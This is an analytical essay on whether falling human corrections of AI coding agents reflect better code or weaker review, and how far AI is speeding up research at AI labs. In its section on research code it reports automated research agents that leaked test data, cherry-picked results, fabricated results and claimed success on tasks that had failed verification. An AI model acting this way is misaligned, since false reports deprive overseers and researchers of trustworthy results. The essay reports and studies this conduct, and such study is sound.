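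Progress is less certain where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress it has found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks. In one of METR's November tests that called for judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well. Anthropic's report of such a large gain on its most open-ended work is still a little suspicious. One explanation for the gain is that vague requests often have checkable results. The engineer whose training jobs were crashing gave Claude very little information, but it was obvious when the crashes stopped.

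Naam argues that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used scores on a general index of AI capabilities to estimate METR-style horizons for models used inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that agents completed in practice at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. This is a serious objection to assuming that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can complete any particular 27-hour job. But real tasks have missing context and unwritten preferences, so a large gap would exist even if agents were improving equally fast on METR's tasks and real work.

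Some of those preferences show up when a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, look at the code. In August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from its first trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged unchanged. Even those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work, mostly because of thin test coverage, poor documentation or untidy code. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do each task themselves.

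The coding company Cognition built a test around this distinction. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blocking, and a solution that misses any of these scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger changes and stricter requirements. It also checks for things that the request did not mention but a careful engineer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

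Cognition also ran eight models on both the new version and the previous one, which shows how much a score depends on the tasks and the standard:

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

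Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores on two versions of a test, the newer of which has harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 10.5 points lower on the newer version than on the older one, where it had beaten OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by only 5.8 points. A change in the work can therefore affect scores more than the difference between two successive models. It can also change how models rank, as Cognition's SWE-2 was ahead of Grok 4.7 on the older version and behind it on the newer one. The comparison exaggerates the effect of harder tasks, because the newer version also has stricter grading.

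Anthropic also has a fixed test, in which it asks each new Claude model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal is very clear, so the results are little evidence of how well Claude handles vague requests, but they are strong evidence that the agents used at Anthropic improved over the period when corrections fell.

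### How much of the decline could be real improvement

METR's trend can give a rough idea of how much success should have risen on work of constant difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks at its time horizon and 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. On the kind of curve METR uses, each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. If success depends less on length, the multiplier might be 1.5. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the agents' success rates should have changed as follows:

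| | Rate at the start | Expected at the end | Reported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tasks of 2–4 hours, March to October 2026 | 23% | 40–49% | 46% |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4–8 hours, March to October 2026 | 13% | 25–32% | 35% |
| Anthropic, open-ended tasks, November 2025 to May 2026 | 26% | 41–49% | 76% |

Better agents could account for nearly all of the improvement at OpenAI. This explanation may fit partly by luck, since Naam found that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work and checked it less carefully, with the two effects cancelling out.

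At Anthropic, the trend accounts for 15 to 23 of the 50 points. Easier work is only one possible explanation for the other 27 to 35. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the public did, so their agents may have improved faster than METR's trend for public models. Staff may also have learned to give better instructions, or stopped objecting to faults they would once have corrected. Easier work could explain a good part of the remaining 27 to 35 points, but it could explain the whole rise only if trivial tasks had filled the open-ended tier.

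## Whether uncorrected faults turn up later

If coding agents need less correction because they make fewer mistakes, fewer mistakes should also slip past reviewers. In the earlier example, escaped defects fall from 10 to 5 per 100 changes when the model improves (Story A), but rise to 25 when checking weakens (Story B). A company that knew how many faults its reviewers had missed could therefore tell the two explanations apart.

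### How escaped defects come to light

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A contributor to Pytest, a popular tool for testing Python programs, changed how it recognises folders that hold installed packages. The change passed review, but the new code looked for a marker file that one common way of installing Python does not create. As a result, Pytest started to run other people's tests. Users were reporting this within 23 days, and a second pull request fixed it two days later.

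The most direct evidence that a fault escaped correction is a production incident, in which something breaks for users. Incidents are hard to overlook, but companies rarely publish how many they have, and many faults never cause one.

When a developer fixes a bug, researchers can trace the lines that the fix removed to the earlier commit (a saved set of changes) that introduced them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites tests in which this line-by-line tracing found the commit that caused the bug in 75% to 91% of cases.

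Reverts, which undo a whole change, are easier to recognise, but a developer who rewrites only the faulty part leaves no revert. Some researchers measure how soon anyone edits the merged lines. This is a poor measure of faults because developers mostly edit code for other reasons. Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of later edits fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

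Security scanners search code for patterns known to be dangerous. Their results are available on the day of the merge, so nobody has to wait for a fault to surface, but a flagged pattern may be harmless in context.

### How the counts can mislead

Suppose a company merged 1,000 AI-written changes a year ago and another 1,000 thirty days ago. Each batch contains 100 faults that reviewers missed, so nothing has improved. The newer changes average 80 lines and the older ones 50. Suppose also that faults surface at a steady rate and that half are known after 88 days, the median delay for the 212 defects that Patel and colleagues collected.

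| | Merged a year ago | Merged 30 days ago | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped faults, found or not | 100 | 100 | none |
| Found so far | 94 | 21 | −78% |
| Found within 30 days of merging | 21 | 21 | none |
| The same, per 1,000 lines | 0.42 | 0.26 | −38% |
| Found within 30 days, if AI search doubles the number found in the newer batch | 21 | 42 | +100% |

If the company counts every fault found so far, the newer code looks 78% better, but only because its faults have had less time to surface. Comparing changes at the same age removes this bias, though counting only the faults found in each change's first 30 days misses about four fifths of them.

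*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used bug fixes in Python projects to identify which of 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people had introduced bugs. It divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and found that agents introduced bugs less often in the later ones. But there was less time to find faults in the later changes before data collection ended in November 2025, which could produce this fall by itself. Comparing agents with people in the same quarter is safer, and agents introduced bugs slightly less often in all four, although chance could readily explain every difference except the last.

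Dividing defects or later commits by lines of code makes verbose code look better. Engineering Enablement reported that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines, which would cut defects per line by 39% if the number of defects in each pull request stayed the same. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 lines for Claude Code's changes and 5.3 for people's. But the median Claude Code change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people. The number of later commits was nearly the same for both, so the difference in length accounts for most of the gap.

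More searching has the opposite effect, making code look worse even when it has not become less secure. Anthropic, for example, reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within the first weeks of a project to look for them.

It can also be unclear who wrote the faulty code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often mix AI-written and human-written code and do not always declare their use of AI. Suppose agents' changes have 8 faults per 100 and people's changes have 4, but agents wrote half of the changes labelled as human. The group labelled as human will then have 6 faults per 100, and agents will seem to make a third more mistakes than people instead of twice as many. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the merged code, which leaves little human code for comparison.

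### AI-written and human-written code after merging

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed every change for the same 30 days, so older changes did not have more time to be fixed. They looked for later pull requests that fixed something in the same file, then used an AI judge, checked against human labels, to decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. Such fixes followed 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

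This is a real but small disadvantage for agents, about one extra repair for every 75 merged changes. The data come from the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed agents' lines about as often as people's overall, but more often to repair them. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After adjusting for project and file type, the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agents' lines, though anything from 5% to 112% would fit the data. The 49% figure is an average over the whole year, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed as new models came out.

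The size of the gap also depends on how researchers decide which later edits were repairs. Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to 854,139 lines that agents and people had merged before August 2025. Agents' code needed about a third less repair than people's when the researchers sorted the edits mainly by keywords, but 37% more when AI models sorted them. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The second estimate deserves more weight because the AI labels agreed with human labels far better than the keywords did. It is also fairly close to Xia and Miller's estimate.

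Estimates of how long merged code lasts depend even more on the method. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a single pull request contained 42% of the lines written by Devin, Cognition's autonomous agent. Across projects, Devin's lines seemed to last slightly longer than people's when every line was weighted equally, but less long when every pull request was. Results also differed widely between projects. In one, developers later changed 17% of the lines from human-supervised agents and 93% of the lines people wrote. In another, they changed 73% and 1%, although the 73% is based on only 30 lines. An average over open-source projects is therefore a weak guide to any one company.

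Some agents look better when judged by reverts. Kraishan found reverts within 90 days for 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 10.5% of Claude Code's, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. However, many of the Codex pull requests came from projects outside the human sample. Kraishan also counted a pull request as reverted if any later commit to its most heavily edited file had a message suggesting a revert, and some of those commits may have undone a different change.

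The security findings conflict as well. Xia and Miller's scanner flagged 14% more problems per line of source code in agents' work than in people's, and the rate of serious problems was 51% higher. Kraishan's scan found a suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The figure for Claude Code alone was 9.5%, but its changes were much longer, so they had more room for such patterns. Codex wrote most of the agents' code in Kraishan's sample, while Xia and Miller's projects used a mixture of agents over a later period, so both results may be right for the tools they covered.

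Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 70% of the pull requests fixing an agent's earlier work were opened by the same agent. A count of human corrections could easily miss these repairs. In Xia and Miller's data, however, people made slightly over half of the bug fixes to agents' lines.

### A company that reviewed less

Stories A and B differ on whether escapes are rising or falling, and comparing agents with people does not show which is happening. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

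The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though they should have become more common if the drop in human corrections had let many more faults through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

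Fast growth can make reverts too small a share of all changes. A revert usually undoes a change merged earlier, when there were fewer changes, but it is counted against the current total. The company's output roughly tripled in a little over a year, or about 8% growth a month. If reverts came three months after the original change, their share would be about a fifth too low. That is not enough to hide the 150% rise in escapes in Story B, unless nobody noticed or reverted most of the extra faults.

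Bug fixes did increase. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The agents may have been creating more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) similarly found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than people's, but that the share of commits that fixed bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects after developers adopted Claude Code, with a median increase of 9.9 percentage points.

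Surveys are less reassuring. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites the 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Higher AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but also lower stability, which broadly means that more releases fail or need urgent repair. The survey cannot establish that AI caused the failures, and it predates the past year's improvement in agents.

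Story B alone is therefore a poor explanation for what happened at He and colleagues' company. Story A alone does not fit well either, because escapes should then have fallen along with the faults. A mixture is more plausible. Suppose, in the earlier example, that corrections halve from 30 to 15 while escapes stay at 10. The number of faulty changes then falls from 40 to 25, and the catch rate from 75% to 60%. If reviewers had still caught 75%, they would have made about 19 corrections, so better code accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in corrections and weaker checking for the rest.

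Review still seems to matter. Across the projects Xia and Miller studied, later editing of agents' code, relative to people's, was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review. The estimate is imprecise and covers all edits, not only repairs, but its direction is what one would expect if reviewers were catching real faults.

### What Anthropic knows about its own escapes

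Anthropic has published one direct finding about uncorrected faults. It estimates that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. All of those bugs had escaped the company's checks at the time, so the automated reviewer can evidently catch mistakes that expert engineers miss. But Anthropic does not say how often the reviewer would have raised a false alarm, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug and still be useless.

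A reviewer this good would help a company whose engineers had stopped checking carefully, but it would not fully replace careful checking. If it caught a third of the 25 escapes in Story B, about 17 would remain, which is more than the original 10. It might also do worse on Claude's code than on the code in the retrospective, which Anthropic attributes to its engineers, because a model may share the misunderstandings of a closely related model.

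Patel and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents often overlook the same problems as people. The researchers gave eleven models the original tasks behind the study's 212 defects, without mentioning the defects. On average, the models completed 61% of the tasks, but only 15% while also avoiding the later defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed 25%. When the researchers described the defect, the average success rate rose to 91%.

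Telling the agents to anticipate problems helped some of them, and raised Opus 5's score by 11 points, but it often made them worse at the original task. Popular sets of code-review instructions did not help. These results show that code can pass all the tests for a task and still contain a fault that users discover months later. An AI judge that relied on those tests would have counted the session as a success. The results don't show that agents are worse than people, since a human developer had made the mistake in every case.

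Anthropic also reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026, though they did not all agree. This is evidence for Story A from people who know the codebase well. However, Anthropic offers it mainly as a judgement of whether other engineers can understand the code and build on it, so it is weaker evidence about hidden faults.

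Even if the staff are right, the company could have many more faults. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so the same fault rate per line would produce eight times as many faults. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Separating Story A from Story B at Anthropic would require knowing how many incidents each batch of changes had caused after the same amount of time. The company did not give those figures alongside its falling correction rate.

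### Errors in research code

Suppose an agent writes the code to compare two training methods and accidentally includes some test questions in the training data for one of them. The code runs normally, and the team adopts that method because it scores three points higher. No incident occurs, nobody reports a bug or reverts the code, and it may last for months because it seems to work. It would count as good code by almost every measure described above.

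A bug can also make a good idea look useless. This kind of bug may be even harder to discover, because a team that has abandoned an idea has little reason to run the experiment again.

Silent faults are common in ordinary software too. In 129 of Patel and colleagues' 212 cases, the test that later exposed the defect failed because the program gave a wrong result, not because it crashed. But Pytest has many users who notice when it behaves oddly. The code for an experiment may have only one user, who doesn't know the right answer because the experiment is meant to find it.

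*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two systems that try to automate the whole research process, from idea to finished paper. The systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. The evaluators needed the code and logs to detect these problems, which someone reading only the final paper could easily miss.

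*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark called MLR-Bench, whose creators found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. It also describes a less obvious error, in which an agent reports a real number but attributes it to the wrong experiment, so a reviewer who searched the logs for that number would find it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that another agent claimed success on all eight of its research tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed when the agent's developer built compulsory checks into the system.

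These cases involve agents from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. There is also no good human baseline. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that relied on language models. The attempt did not fully reproduce any of the studies that had working code. If human research is this unreliable, a high error rate among agents does not prove that automation has made research less reliable.

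*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI's research errors will be harder to catch because they may not resemble the mistakes reviewers are used to, agents can produce far more research than people can check, and training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct. This is mostly a prediction, although Wen and colleagues' experiment with misleading programs supports the last point. Chan and colleagues note, however, that AI systems leave extensive logs, which could make their work easier to audit than a person's. The logs help only if a person or another AI system reads them.

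The evidence on research code does not favour Story A or Story B. Nobody has published a count of silent errors in AI-run experiments at a leading company, for the period when corrections fell or for any other.

Some research errors lie outside the code. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of experiments and resolved all but one of the technical obstacles they met. But a human expert's main criticism of one project was that its conclusions went far beyond what its limited experiments could support.

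## Whether better code means automated research

If the first three premises hold, and staff correct coding agents less often because the agents write better code, a research team would spend less time repairing software. It would still have to choose its experiments, wait for computing time and decide whether to believe the results. Premise 4, that code needing less correction means more automated research, therefore depends on how much of the job is coding and on what happens to the rest of the job when coding takes less effort.

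In a weak sense, better coding agents do automate AI research, because building software is part of that research and an agent that does it without help takes over work from people. But forecasters and regulators usually ask a stronger question, such as whether AI could soon run the whole research process or has already made it much faster.

### Which parts of research corrections can reach

Epoch AI's scheme, which OpenAI uses, divides AI research into six phases. Ho, in *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D*, proposed it as a way to track automation. The title refers to a US government database that describes occupations by the tasks they involve. Take a team that wants to know whether removing repetitive text from the training data would improve a model:

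| Phase | What the team does | What corrections to code can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Picks this question over others that need the same chips | Nothing |
| Design | Chooses the size of the test model and a fair comparison | Very little |
| Build | Writes the filter and the training code | Most of the faults that people notice |
| Run | Starts the training and watches for crashes | Failures that a person has to fix |
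| Analyse | Judges whether a one-point gain is real or luck | Bugs in the analysis, but not a wrong reading of correct numbers |
| Communicate | Tells other teams what to adopt | Almost nothing |

A company that counts corrections in every agent session, whatever the task, can learn a little more than one that counts only corrections to code. For example, if a researcher plans an experiment with an agent, an AI judge can assess that session. But the count still covers only the work that people give to agents. If researchers choose their questions in meetings because agents choose badly, there are no sessions in which to correct the agents' choices, so their poor judgement doesn't appear in the count.

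Agents seem to be weaker outside the build phase. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch studies AI but does not build frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to work at an AI lab. AI is also improving quickly at these tasks. When Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task.

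Whether research would continue without people is a more demanding test of automation than how often people correct AI-written code. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines AI R&D as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls arbitrary. Long before that, AI might reach what Cotra calls adequacy, where research would continue without people, however slowly.

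If a lab's agents wrote perfect code but could not choose an experiment, the correction rate would be zero. The lab would still fall short even of adequacy, because its research would stop soon after the staff left.

### How much faster coding speeds up the whole

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much they gain by speeding up one part of a program. It applies equally well to a research project:

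speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on one part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes ten days, four of them spent coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes half a day and the project takes six and a half days, which is about 1.5 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six days, a speed-up of about 1.7.

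Further improvements in coding therefore save less and less time. If coding became sixteen times faster instead of eight, the project would take 6.25 days, only 4% less. Fewer corrections could save more than that if correcting agents takes up much of the remaining time. Suppose people spend one of the other six days checking and correcting the agent's code. Halving that time would cut the project from 6.5 days to 6, so a 50% fall in corrections would shorten the project by about 8%.

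Anthropic described the shift of its bottleneck to human code review as a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental execution, which implies that *p* is large. If that is right, execution might take 90% of researchers' time instead of 40%, and making all of it eight times faster would make research 4.7 times faster. That estimate is optimistic because part of execution is waiting for training runs to finish. An agent can shorten a run by making the training code more efficient, but it cannot skip the run.

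Critics of this argument reply that the hard part of research is choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. Suppose a team has enough chips to run ten experiments a month and can write the code for ten. If agents let it write code for eighty, it can still run only ten, so it gains nothing unless it can tell which of the eighty are most promising. It also has to know that the ten results are right, since one silent bug could lead it to spend the next month on a bad idea.

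The team could avoid some of these choices by running all eighty experiments at an eighth of the size and scaling up the best. This works when small experiments predict the results of large ones, and fails when an effect appears only at scale. So execution can probably replace judgement more in some research areas than in others.

Anthropic accepts part of the reply. In April 2026 it wrote, in a passage quoted by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, that the acceleration from AI was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic's argument leaves judgement to people, but if agents take over the execution, people's judgement would limit the pace of research.

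### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, provides good evidence of how much of a gain in coding reaches the finished product outside the AI labs. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

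Developers who had adopted all three produced far more code, but the gain shrank at each later stage:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same pattern appears with each tool separately. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (packaged versions of the software with their own version numbers) by 20%.

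Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. How much of a gain passes through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output from earlier stages can make up for scarce human effort. It is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above one when either can largely replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

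At that elasticity, even unlimited code has a limited effect. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. If human effort stays fixed, unlimited input from the previous stage can multiply the stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3). That limit is a 26% gain when θ is 0.5 and roughly a doubling when θ is 0.9.

The study was not an experiment, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but they can't exclude it entirely. They also had little information about the quality of the software, and they counted a release with ten new features the same as a release with one. Still, users do not seem to have gained much. In four large app marketplaces,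 the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise.

The loss could be smaller at an AI lab than on GitHub. Research code often exists to answer one question, so it can be valuable even if no one releases it. In the model, a tool also raises final output more when it enters at a later stage, because fewer human bottlenecks remain. AI labs already use agents to review code and monitor training runs, so they should keep more of the gain in coding than most of the projects in the study.

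### What eight times as much code is worth

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa tried to estimate the actual gain in a July 2026 note, and argued that Anthropic's researchers were probably achieving more than twice as much as they would without coding agents. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

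Kwa starts from the amount of code, which is different from the speed of writing it. In the ten-day project above, the team writes the same code as before but finishes sooner. If all its projects kept the same mix of work, the team's code output could rise by at most two thirds, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise is possible only if researchers now write far more code for each piece of research, for example to test more variants or build better tools. The dispute is about how much this extra code is worth.

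Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and write extra code only where it helps. In the simplest version of his model, uplift equals *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increased and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8, uplift is about 2.8 when β is 50% and about 2.3 when β is 40%, as in the example above.

The estimated uplift barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers spend less of their time coding once it becomes fast. To still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times faster per hour, and all the time they save goes into other research. Uplift is then 2.75. If code replaces other work well (an elasticity of 2), researchers spend most of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times faster, which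 gives an uplift of 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with high-stakes code, uplift was 2.3 to 2.7.

These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and uplift falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when he thinks AI already wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters.

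The assumption that people use their time sensibly is harder to defend. Kwa reports that his colleagues at METR generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, including a web interface for watching agents and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Some people may also write more code than they need because coding with agents is fun.

The GitHub data suggest that this matters a great deal. Developers there wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, for which Kwa's simplest formula predicts an uplift of about 4.2 if they used to spend half their time coding. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and made 1.3 times as many releases. If Anthropic's results grew as little relative to its code as these developers' releases did, its eightfold increase in code would mean an uplift of only about 1.2. That is probably too low, because many GitHub projects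 are hobbies and Anthropic's staff have more reason to concentrate on code that matters. But it shows how much Kwa's estimate depends on the assumption about time.

The elasticities in the two analyses also describe different trade-offs. Demirer and colleagues hold the human effort at each later stage fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 therefore does not necessarily contradict Kwa's view that values below 0.5 are implausible. It also cannot simply replace the higher value in his model, where it would require Anthropic's staff to code about 270 times faster per hour.

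Anthropic staff give even higher estimates. In a March 2026 company survey, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

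A company's research as a whole speeds up by less than its researchers' uplift, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up is roughly the researchers' uplift to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power of 0.45. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

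### Broader measures at Anthropic and Google

These calculations are attempts to infer the state of research from the state of the code. Anthropic has also tried to measure the automation of research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's R&D is done by AI. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

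The February figure casts some doubt on Premise 4. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were already merging almost six times as much code per person as they had before AI, and Claude's success on open-ended tasks was rising quickly, but Claude still led almost none of the research. Either agents can write a great deal of good code before they lead any research, or the index defines leading strictly, or both. In any of these cases, a fall in corrections during the winter would have been a poor indicator of the index's value.

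The rapid rise since then fits Premise 4 better, although such an index can exaggerate sudden change. If Claude's contribution to many tasks grew from just under the threshold to just over it, the index would jump even though the work had changed only a little. Claude also did most of the rating. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such measures, which should help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation projects more than a year ahead from about six months of change, so a small error in the ratings could move the date considerably.

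AI writes most of Google's production code, but the company reported in October that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. According to Decrypt, Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

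Both statements could be true. Suppose improvements are getting harder to find, and Google's progress would have slowed by a third without AI. If AI made up the difference, the index would rise as steadily as before, even though AI was a major factor. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to later models than the October report covered. But if Google's October explanation was complete, AI seems unlikely to have been a major factor in Argon's own score.

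Google's October finding implies that a company can hand most of its coding to AI and see no measurable change in how fast its models improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of research at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use for eleven weeks, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

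The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

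A faster pace at Anthropic could come from buying more chips or hiring more researchers rather than from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

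If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the 1.8 implied by Kwa's simplest model and Greenblatt's formula, even though one estimate starts from benchmark scores and the other from lines of code. The agreement is some reason to take Kwa's estimate seriously, but both estimates have such wide margins of error that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

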